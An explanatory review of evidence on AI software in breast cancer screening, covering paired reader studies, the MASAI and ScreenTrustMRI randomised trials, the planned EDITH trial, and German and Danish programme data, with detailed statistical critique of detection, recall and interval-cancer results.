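Mia's maker had advised recalibrating the software's threshold for Aberdeen, but there was no time to do so. The software flagged 14.6% of the women, up from 13.0% in the earlier archive study. In an English project, described in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each screening centre to choose that centre's threshold. At the rate women attended in Aberdeen, collecting that many cases would take about four months.

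A threshold carefully calibrated on archived images can also perform differently in live use. Dembrower and colleagues chose the threshold at which one radiologist plus AI found 2% more cancers than two radiologists in 6,625 old examinations. In live use, the gain was 4%. The larger gain was welcome, but it came with more flags for the panel to discuss, and the team concluded that services may need to recalibrate repeatedly.

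### Helping a radiologist who reads alone

All the studies described so far took place in programmes with double reading. South Korea's national programme uses a single reader, so the AI-STREAM study there is closer to American practice. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, report preliminary results for 24,543 women at six academic hospitals. A breast radiologist with more than ten years' experience read each mammogram and recorded a decision, which the system locked. The radiologist then saw the AI software's score and marks and recorded a second decision.

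With the software, the radiologists found 140 cancers instead of 123, an increase of 13.8%. Recalls barely changed, rising from 1,100 to 1,113. The radiologists found 17 more cancers with only 13 more recalls, so they must have used the software to drop some recalls as well as to add some.

This is an impressive result, but the design favours the software in two ways. Like some of the early CAD studies, it credits the software with every cancer found on a second look. Radiologists also decided whom to recall after seeing the software's result. If a radiologist dropped a woman with cancer because of a low score, she might have had no further tests, and the team would have learned of the mistake only if she was diagnosed later. The team plans to report interval cancers after linking its data to the national cancer registry.

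Most radiologists who read screening mammograms in South Korea are not breast specialists, so Chang and colleagues asked general radiologists to read the same images in a simulation that did not affect anyone's care. They found 95 cancers without AI and 120 with it, an increase of 26%, while their recall rate rose from 6.3% to 6.9%. AI helped them more than it helped the specialists, but specialists reading without AI still found more cancers (123) and recalled about a third fewer women.

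### Five studies side by side

| Place and product | What the software did | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Insight MMG | Replaced one of two radiologists | 4.5 → 4.7 | 2.9% → 2.8% |
| Stockholm, Insight MMG | Joined two radiologists | 4.5 → 4.8 | 2.9% → 3.1% |
| Germany, Transpara 1.7 | Joined two radiologists | 6.8 → 7.5 | 4.5% → 5.5% |
| Aberdeen, Mia 3 | Joined two radiologists | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 5.0% |
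| Aberdeen, Mia 3 (partly simulated) | Joined two radiologists, but replaced the second where it agreed with the first on no recall | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 4.4% |
| Córdoba, Transpara 1.7 | Cleared low-risk examinations and supported two radiologists on the rest | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |
| South Korea, Insight MMG | Supported one radiologist | 5.0 → 5.7 | 4.5% → 4.5% |

Cancer detection rose in every row of the table, across three products and five countries. An AI reader that finds cancers in archived mammograms also finds them in newly screened women, including cancers that two experienced radiologists missed.

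The table doesn't show which product is best, because no study tested two products on the same women. Insight MMG raised detection by 4% in Stockholm and 14% in South Korea, and the main reason is probably the difference in what it was compared with. In Stockholm it replaced the second radiologist, so it could raise detection only by finding more cancers than that radiologist did. The South Korean study had no second radiologist, so detection rose with every cancer Insight MMG added to the first radiologist's findings.

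The baselines also differ. Aberdeen's detection rate was high partly because British screens are three years apart, a gap the pandemic had lengthened. De Vries and colleagues also suspect that the radiologists read more carefully because they knew they were in a study. The radiologists' detection rate was 9.7 per 1,000, up from 8.0 in the earlier archive study at the same site, while their recall rate was lower. If they did read more carefully, the software had fewer missed cancers to find than it would in an ordinary year.

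*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM with the randomised MASAI trial and calculated that AI raises detection by 13%. The confidence interval runs from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more. It is wider than the interval for ScreenTrustCAD or MASAI alone because there are only three results and they disagree. The review reports the figure for completeness but advises against using it. The figure averages the effect of replacing a radiologist with software and the effect of assisting one, so it does not describe any service that a programme could choose.

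## Randomised trials and interval cancers

Paired studies cannot compare interval cancer rates, so that comparison requires randomly assigning women to two groups, one screened with AI and one screened without it.

Interval cancers are the most informative result a screening trial can produce within a few years. They include cancers that readers overlooked, they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and finding harmless cancers does not lower their number. But they are rare and slow to appear. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, other researchers were testing a newer version of the software. The trial recorded 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

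### How MASAI worked

MASAI took place at four screening sites in south-west Sweden, and Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The trial was open to every woman eligible for screening, including those with breast implants or a history of breast cancer, and only 0.2% of those who attended opted out.

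After each woman had her mammogram as usual, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of two groups, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7 scored the examination from 1 to 10, and the score determined what happened next. The counts below are for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

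| Score | Women | Radiologists | Software's marks | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | None | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Shown | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Shown | 208 | 72.3 |

(The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which went to ordinary double reading.)

Radiologists knew the score from the start but read the images once before looking at any marks. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This group of 490 women had 136 of the 244 cancers found.

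Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score in advance because it would bias them. They expected radiologists to recall women more readily when they knew that cancer was common among the images in front of them, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare. Evans and colleagues had found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to make use of this effect. The risk is that a cancer will be missed in a woman with a low score, because only one radiologist reads her images and has good reason to expect no cancer. In the group with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found, but that figure does not measure how many cancers they missed.

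The radiologists necessarily knew which group they were reading, but they did not choose it. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die and read the control group on a 1 to 3 or the AI group on a 4 to 6.

### More cancers found, with fewer readings

The team published its results in three stages. The 2023 report by Lång and colleagues was a safety check on the first 80,000 women, and the team could have stopped the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported screening results for all participants in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The team published the interval cancer results in 2026.

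| | 2023: AI | 2023: no AI | 2025: AI | 2025: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In 2023, the difference in cancer detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the analysis of all the women, the difference was 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

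The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group and 76 more detected cancers, so it found the extra cancers with almost no extra false alarms. In the paired studies where software joined two radiologists, there were between 5 and 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer. MASAI's single reading probably helped, because a second reader raises more false alarms as well as finding more cancers.

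Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction in the first report equalled 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. They based this on a typical speed of 50 examinations an hour and did not time the readings themselves.

### No worse, but not shown to be better

Gommers and colleagues counted 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of these rates, 0.88, is the source of the 12% reduction in many headlines. The AI group had 11 fewer women with interval cancers.

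The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading. Lång and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept a ratio of up to 1.20, and say they chose it by weighing interval cancers against workload. In a group of this size, a 20% rise would mean about 19 more women with an interval cancer. Whether that would be acceptable in exchange for saving nearly half the readings is a value judgement, and a patient might see it differently from the manager of a screening unit.

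Comparing the observed ratio with the margin must allow for chance. When events are this rare, the uncertainty depends almost entirely on their number. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15. Dividing and multiplying 0.88 by e^(1.96 × 0.15), which is about 1.35, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, the same interval that Gommers and colleagues report.

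The upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion for counting AI-supported screening as no worse. But the interval also includes 1.00, which means no difference, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, about 41% of such trials would still show a gap at least this large by chance (p = 0.41).

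Much of the coverage did not make clear that the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the reduction as a finding, as does *MASAI RCT* from ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, goes further and calls the decreases significant. Bertolaccini and colleagues correctly describe the reduction as nonsignificant, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, says only that the rate was non-inferior.

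The trial only narrowly showed that AI was no worse. By the same approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the top of the interval past the 1.20 margin. Equal numbers, 93 in each group, would have given an interval of 0.75 to 1.33 and also missed the margin. The trial could therefore conclude that AI was no worse only if the AI group had a noticeably lower rate of interval cancers than the control group. Lång and colleagues had planned for at least an 80% chance of meeting the margin, but with this few interval cancers the chance was only about one in four if AI truly made no difference.

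The result is still evidence against a 20% increase in interval cancers with AI. If the true increase were 20%, a ratio as low as 0.88 would occur in only about one in 50 trials. But the trial was much too small to confirm a modest benefit. At these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

### Which interval cancers were fewer

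Gommers and colleagues also reported counts of the more worrying kinds of interval cancer, but only descriptively, without claiming that the differences were due to more than chance. The ranges in the last three rows below come from the formula above.

| Interval cancers | AI | No AI | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | −12% | −35% to +18% |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | −16% | −38% to +14% |
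| Large (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 | −21% | −48% to +21% |
| Not luminal A | 43 | 59 | −27% | −51% to +8% |

The last row excludes slow-growing luminal A tumours, leaving the more aggressive ones. It shows the largest difference, but even that is still consistent with no effect. The three categories also overlap: a large, invasive, triple-negative tumour is counted in all of them, so the three favourable rows are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

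The direction of the result is still encouraging, because the AI group had 16 fewer aggressive interval cancers than the control group. If AI only found slow-growing tumours earlier and left the dangerous ones to surface between screens, as some fear, the two groups should have had about the same number. A larger trial should test this difference as a prespecified outcome.

The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But extra detections raise sensitivity even if they prevent no interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

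### Why the archives promised more

Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. In other archives of mammograms, the version of Transpara used in MASAI had given its top score to 45% of interval cancers. A 12% reduction in interval cancers looks disappointing compared with these figures.

Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, since MASAI's result is compatible with a true reduction of 20% or 30%, though not 45%. There are also good reasons to expect a smaller reduction in a trial than in a study of archived mammograms.

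Most importantly, the archive figures describe what AI might add to an existing programme, while MASAI also removed the second reader from 92% of examinations. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which would be about 23 cancers in a group the size of MASAI's. The true loss was probably smaller, because the examinations most likely to contain cancer still had two readers. Even so, the software had to make up for that loss before it could reduce interval cancers.

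Even when a cancer gets the top score, radiologists still have to recall the woman for it to be found. At the control group's rate, 40,000 women would have about 70 interval cancers, and about 32 of these (45%) would score 10. In the first report, radiologists had to recognise such cases among 2,875 women with that score, and they recalled 416. Some of the cancers would have shown little to recognise, as with many of the Bergen cases in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

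The software also gave fewer top scores in MASAI than expected. Its maker had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, and it did so when Larsen and colleagues tested it on the Norwegian archive. In MASAI's first report, 7% of examinations scored 10. Fewer women therefore had a second reader, probably including fewer women with early, subtle cancers.

MASAI cannot show how much each of these reasons contributed. A third group, in which AI was added to two radiologists instead of replacing one of them, would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of removing a reader.

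### One centre, one product

All of MASAI's mammograms came from one model of machine, the GE Senographe Pristina, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read them with one AI product. Lång and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that the trial closely resembled ordinary screening, because it excluded nobody and few women opted out. They also argue that technical differences will probably matter less than differences between radiologists.

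The first reply is fair. The second is hard to accept after Aberdeen, where a routine upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the rate at which another AI product flagged women. A radiologist's rate would not change that much overnight. MASAI's design offers some protection, because a radiologist would still read every examination and a shift in scores would mainly change how many get a second reader. But if scores shifted downward, some women who should have had a second reader would not get one, and the change would be easy to miss.

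The radiologists were also experienced. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. This restriction might have favoured the AI group, but Lång and colleagues point out that it excluded only one radiologist. They accept that the results may not apply to services with less experienced readers. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

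The software has changed since the trial, and the team plans to keep the mammograms so that it can run newer versions on them. This would help catch a version that performs worse, but it would be another retrospective test, with the radiologists' decisions already fixed.

MASAI also tested a package, so its results apply to the combination of the score, the marks, the single reading and the instruction to recall the top 1%. A hospital that buys the same software but organises the reading differently is doing something the trial did not test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, and quotes Kristina Lång, who led the trial, as calling it "a rather low bar to get started". The experience of a Scottish team suggests it can be harder, as their ageing IT system failed to deliver nearly 5,000 women's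 images to the software. Lång gave better advice to ecancer, stressing tested products and continuous monitoring.

### ScreenTrustMRI: a score followed by a scan

In MASAI, AI helped radiologists read mammograms. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in Stockholm, used AI to decide who should also have a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan after radiologists had called their mammogram normal. MRI finds more cancers than mammography but costs too much to offer to everyone.

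*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the software, AISmartDensity, which several of the paper's authors developed. The software combines three estimates from the mammogram: the woman's underlying risk of breast cancer, how likely her breast tissue is to hide a tumour, and whether there are suspicious signs. The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and put 4,555 (7.6%) in the high-risk group. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, which randomly assigned them to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening alone.

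The trial's main outcome was late detection over 27 months. A cancer counted as late if it was an interval cancer, was invasive and larger than 15 mm, or had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 4.8 late detections per 1,000 women offered MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 women not offered it, which is about 3 women compared with 17 in a trial of this size. Offering MRI avoided roughly one late detection for every 47 women offered a scan, even though 16% of them never had it.

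This effect is far larger than any in MASAI, but it is an effect of MRI, because every woman in both groups had a high AI score and only the offer of a scan was randomised. Women in the control group did not benefit from their high scores, and their cancers were found late at more than five times the rate among women offered MRI. A correct AI warning helped when the screening service followed it with a test that could detect what the mammogram had not shown.

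The evidence that the AI chose the right women comes from comparing them with women it rated low-risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison. Fewer than 3 per 1,000 of the low-risk women had a late detection, so the women the AI chose had about nine times their risk. The trial cannot show how much better AI chooses than another method, because nobody was randomly assigned to be selected in another way.

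The nearest comparison is with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, in whom mammograms miss more cancers. Salim and colleagues found 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, against 16.5 in DENSE. Hall reports that MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in Stockholm and 4.1 in DENSE. Differences this large probably reflect better selection of women for MRI in Stockholm, although the trials also differed in country, period and the ages of the women.

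The definition of late detection probably makes MRI look slightly better than it is. Of the 36 cancers that the scans found, about a quarter measured 17 mm or more and three had spread to lymph nodes. If all of those counted as late, the MRI group would have well over three cases. The final figure therefore apparently leaves out tumours found by the extra scan, although a tumour of the same size found at a control woman's next mammogram would count. This problem does not affect the reduction in interval cancers, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the groups.

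The benefit to a whole screening programme depends on how many women accept MRI. If all 4,555 high-risk women had been offered MRI and had benefited as much as the participants did, there would have been about 97 fewer late detections among the 59,810 women screened. Only 34% of those invited joined the trial, and with that uptake there would have been about 33 fewer. Uptake might be higher in ordinary care, since women who joined the trial had only a 50% chance of a scan. The trial took place at one hospital, the software is not approved for clinical use, and the researchers want longer follow-up to learn whether the scans prevent deaths.

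### EDITH: a larger trial in England

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its cost as £10 million. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), gives a planned enrolment of 660,000 women, more than six times as many as in MASAI, at about 30 screening centres.

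The trial randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on a given day has her mammogram read in the same way. There are three ways:

- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, with AI in place of the second.
- AI first, followed by one human reader if the score is low and two if it is high. A very high score always goes to arbitration.

In both AI groups, humans arbitrate disagreements about recall. The last method is close to MASAI's. The other is the replacement whose effect Dembrower and colleagues could only estimate, because two radiologists still read every mammogram in their Stockholm study.

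Each centre will use one approved AI product, chosen at random from those in the trial. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will also run the competing products on the same mammograms and compare their accuracy for each make of mammography machine. This design addresses two criticisms of the earlier evidence, that MASAI tested only one product and that the paired studies could not compare products.

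In EDITH, if a woman's clinic day is assigned to AI but the software cannot read her images, two humans will read them and her result will still count in the AI group. The trial will therefore measure the overall effect of adopting AI in a screening service, including on women whose images the software cannot read.

The two primary outcomes are detection and recall. The researchers consider one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's first report, and they will count recall as no worse if it rises by up to two per 1,000. As registered, the trial has to show that the gain in detection is at least one per 1,000, and it will usually fail to show this if the true gain is exactly one.

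Results on interval cancers, a secondary outcome, will come later. British screens are three years apart and enrolment is due to end in November 2028, so a full count is unlikely before the end of 2031. With about 220,000 women in each group and MASAI's rate of interval cancers, EDITH would have roughly a 40% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The real chance should be higher, because three years of follow-up will include more interval cancers than MASAI's two years, although some of the additional cancers will have been undetectable at the original screen.

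## Population-scale use in Germany and Denmark

Screening services in Germany and Denmark began using AI in 2021, two years before MASAI's first report. Studies of the two programmes cover about 580,000 women, more than five times as many as MASAI. But the studies were not randomised, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the software from other differences between women screened with and without it.

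### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use AI

The German study, PRAIM, ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers. The software, Vara MG, scored every mammogram, but radiologists got its full help only in the image viewer that came with it. Radiologists could choose between this viewer and the usual one for each examination. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report from the AI viewer. In 59% of the AI group, only one reader did, so PRAIM mostly tested double reading in which one of the two radiologists had AI.

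The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal", but radiologists still had to read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert called the "safety net" appeared if a radiologist had passed the findings as normal. The software showed nothing for the remaining 42%.

Radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklists before they chose a viewer, which spoiled the planned comparison. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which had a tab listing only those, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not zoom in on all four images at once for part of the study, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference. The team learned of this from feedback sessions during the study and had to change its analysis plan.

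As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms and cancers, so the comparison understated how useful AI was for finding cancer.

### Raw and adjusted results

Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weighting to correct for the normal tag and for which set of radiologists read each examination. This method weights each examination by its estimated probability of being in the other group.

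Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 normal-tagged examinations and 1,000 others, and use AI for 90% of the normal-tagged ones and 30% of the others. The 900 normal-tagged examinations read with AI count as 0.1 each and the 100 read without it count as 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of 90. Among the others, the 300 read with AI count as 0.7 each and the 700 read without it count as 0.3 each, so both groups have a total weight of 210. Weighting changes the normal-tagged share from 75% of the pair's readings with AI and 12.5% of those without it to 30% of both.

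The table shows the raw and fully adjusted results. The "tag only" rows apply the overall share of normal tags to each group's published counts, without correcting for differences between radiologists.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, fully adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
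| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Women recalled, fully adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The AI group has the higher detection rate in all three versions of the analysis. The recall result depends much more on the corrections. Correcting for the tag makes the AI group's recall rate look worse, because normal-tagged examinations rarely lead to recall and the AI group had more of them. The excess disappears only after the correction for radiologists, so the sets of radiologists who used AI most must also have recalled the most women.

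That is plausible, since radiologists differ a lot in how readily they recall women, and comparing the same radiologists with and without AI is the right approach. Still, the sites recalled 16% more women in the AI group than in the control group, which is not apparent from the headline result of more cancers with no more recalls.

### How much depends on the model

The adjusted results barely change when the statistical model is changed. Correcting for individual radiologists instead of sets of radiologists gives 19.0% more cancers detected and 1.5% fewer recalls. Adding age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist leaves the increase in cancer detection at 17.6%.

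Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which they replaced AI use with a made-up intervention that could have no effect, while keeping the bias from radiologists' reading habits. A sound model should show no effect, and theirs gave an average difference in detection of 0.8%, with a range from −9.9% to +11.6%. The observed increase of 17.6% is outside that range, so the known bias is unlikely to have produced it. But the test covers only biases that the researchers knew about and built in.

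The published counts show a possible bias. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough to trigger the safety net. The software calculated these scores before anyone read the images, so AI use cannot have caused the difference. The main model corrects for the normal tag but not for the safety net. If the difference persists among examinations read by the same radiologists, it makes AI look better at finding cancer than it was.

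The control group was also partly exposed to AI. A radiologist who switched viewers because an examination had no normal tag knew that the software had not cleared it, and may have read it more carefully. This extra care would make the benefit of AI look smaller.

The safety net also provides a check that does not depend on weighting. In the AI group, 204 women (0.8 per 1,000 screened) were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted an alert. The other radiologist may have flagged some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' statement that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. The alerts therefore added at most 0.8 cancers per 1,000, slightly less than the model's estimate of 1.0 but within its confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.7.

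So the increase in detection is probably real, though it may be smaller than 18%. The claim that recalls did not rise depends almost entirely on the model. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which sells the software, but the team has published its anonymised data and code, so other researchers can test the analysis.

### Denmark: before and after

Denmark's Capital Region, whose screening programme covers about 220,000 women, introduced AI for everyone on 18 November 2021. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the 13 months before that date with those screened in the 11 months after it. The programme used AI much as MASAI did. One radiologist read the examinations with low AI scores, and two read the rest with AI support. A low score meant 5 or less out of 10 at first, and 7 or less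 from May 2022.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Recalled without cancer | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| PPV of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists also did 33.5% fewer readings. This is the most certain result because it follows directly from having one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms of two-thirds of the women.

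The longer gap between screens, shown in the last row of the table, is the biggest problem for the detection result. The programme is meant to screen women every two years, but it was running almost four months late before AI and almost nine months late afterwards. A longer gap gives more cancers time to grow large enough to see. The typical gap increased by 18%, and so did the detection rate. If detection rose in proportion to the gap, the delay alone would explain the whole increase. The true effect of the delay is probably smaller, because some of the extra cancers would cause symptoms before the late appointment.

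*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, by the programme's head, Vejborg (2026), gives detection rates for women with similar gaps between screenings. Detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000 among women who had waited 2.33 to 2.66 years. It also rose among women with shorter and longer gaps, but those increases could be due to chance.

This suggests that the delay is not the whole explanation. But in the AI period, the women who had waited longest had the lowest detection rate (7.7 per 1,000), even though a longer wait should raise it. The women who waited less must have differed in other ways. Vejborg mentions that the programme gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer. These women made up about the same share of those screened in both periods, but if priority gave them shorter waits during the AI period, it could have raised detection in the group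 that showed the clearest gain.

The 20% fall in recalls has a different weakness, because it compares AI with a year when the recall rate was unusually high. The rate was 2.5% in the previous screening round, from July 2018 to September 2020, and rose to 3.09% in the months before AI. With AI it fell to 2.46%, which is hardly different from the earlier round.

Single reading may also explain part of the fall, and it probably kept false alarms down in MASAI too. The recall rate was 2.72% before May 2022, when the programme raised the cut-off for single reading, and 2.29% afterwards.

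Before buying the software, the region ran a simulation on 114,421 past examinations. It predicted 25% fewer false positives and about the same sensitivity (69.7%, compared with 70.8% for radiologists alone). In practice, false positives fell by 32%, roughly as predicted, and detection rose. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated programme automatically recalled women with the highest scores, whereas in the real one a radiologist always decides.

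### What the interval cancers show

Neither original study could show whether interval cancers had fallen. The Danish team followed some women for only 180 days, which is too short to count missed cancers, according to an editorial summarised in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Eisemann and colleagues left the question to a follow-up after two to three years. The question matters a good deal in Germany, where DCIS accounted for more than half of the adjusted increase in cancers.

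A later abstract by Lauritzen and colleagues does report interval cancers, apparently from the same Danish programme. It covers 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. With AI, cancer detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000, sensitivity from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the "interval cancer ratio" fell from 30.3% to 26.7%.

The last two results are equivalent, because the interval cancer ratio (interval cancers divided by the sum of interval and screen-detected cancers) equals 100% minus sensitivity. Like sensitivity in MASAI, the ratio can improve when screening detects more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall.

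The abstract's figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women both before AI (6.5 × 30.3 ÷ 69.7) and with it (7.8 × 26.7 ÷ 73.3). The ratio therefore improved only because screening found more cancers, and women were about as likely as before to have a cancer diagnosed in the two years after a negative result.

The steady interval cancer rate is less encouraging than the abstract's conclusion that AI improves screening through earlier detection. If AI were finding cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen. The conclusion could still be right if the extra cancers would have surfaced only after two years. Longer gaps between screens might also have left women with more cancers to find and to miss, in which case a steady rate would be a good result. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish whether either explanation is correct.

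The numbers are still large enough to be informative. If the ratio covers all the women, the two periods had about 770 interval cancers, compared with 175 in MASAI. The approximation used for MASAI gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 1.16 for the ratio of the two rates, which only just includes the 12% reduction that Gommers and colleagues observed.

The longer comparison also supports the suspicion that the first one overestimated the fall in false positives. Specificity rose from 97.9% to 98.3%, so false positives fell by about a fifth, compared with a third in the first comparison.

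### Other programmes

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists five non-randomised studies of AI in use, including the German study and the first Danish one. Detection rose in all five, with a pooled increase of 22%, compared with 13% in the randomised and paired studies, although the confidence intervals overlap. The German and Danish studies each found an increase of 18%. The other three studies, whose results were much less precise, found increases of 30%, 54% and 65%. Chance and selective publication are likely to be part of the reason that the least precise studies found the largest increases.

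The change in recalls varied between studies. Recalls rose by 13% in a Spanish programme where AI supported two readers and fell by 21% in one of the studies of AI with tomosynthesis. Across the six studies in the review that reported recalls, including MASAI, they fell by 5% on average, with a confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 12% rise. A service that adopts AI can reasonably expect to find more cancers, but it cannot predict its recall rate from other services' results.

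Comparisons between calendar years are hard to interpret for the same reason as the Danish results. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* reports more stage 1 invasive cancers in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019, but the pandemic changed who came for screening and when.

### What scale adds and what it cannot replace

The clearest advantage of large studies is that they reveal rare errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or one in about 5,800. In Denmark, Vejborg reports 14 among 53,438 low-risk examinations, or one in about 3,800. A study of a few thousand women might not have included any such cases. All 14 Danish women had a lesion that was new or had changed since their last mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two images, but the software had no access to the earlier ones. Both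 counts leave out any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

Large programmes also include more kinds of equipment and more radiologists. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* covers 22,673 women screened on three makes of machine, but only 115 had a screen-detected cancer, with about 26 of those expected on the least-used machine. PRAIM had 2,881 cancers and did not exclude radiologists for lack of experience. Its thresholds also produced rates closer to those intended than the thresholds in Aberdeen did. Vara had set them on older German mammograms to tag 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%, and in live use the rates were 56.7% and 1.5%.

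AI can still fail at one of the 12 sites even if the average result is good. Eisemann and colleagues report that detection rose by between 12% and 23% in every group by age, breast density and screening round, but they do not report detection by make of machine. The company also updated its AI models three times during the study, which is realistic but means that the results cannot be attributed to any one version.

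A larger sample does not make up for the lack of random assignment. PRAIM analysed more than four times as many women as MASAI, but its weighting loses much of that advantage because examinations by radiologists who nearly always or never used AI count for very little. Its confidence interval for detection is about as wide as that of a simple randomised comparison with half as many cancers. In Denmark, screening twice as many women would have given a more precise estimate of the combined effect of AI and late appointments, but it would not have separated the two effects.

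Screening services can randomise at scale if they plan the comparison before they start using the software. EDITH randomises clinic days, so neither a radiologist's preference for a viewer nor a backlog of appointments can determine which women are screened with AI.

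## Extra cancers found: earlier detection or overdiagnosis

In nearly every study of AI in actual screening, radiologists found more cancers with AI, but there is much weaker evidence that fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Each extra cancer may have been caught early or overdiagnosed.

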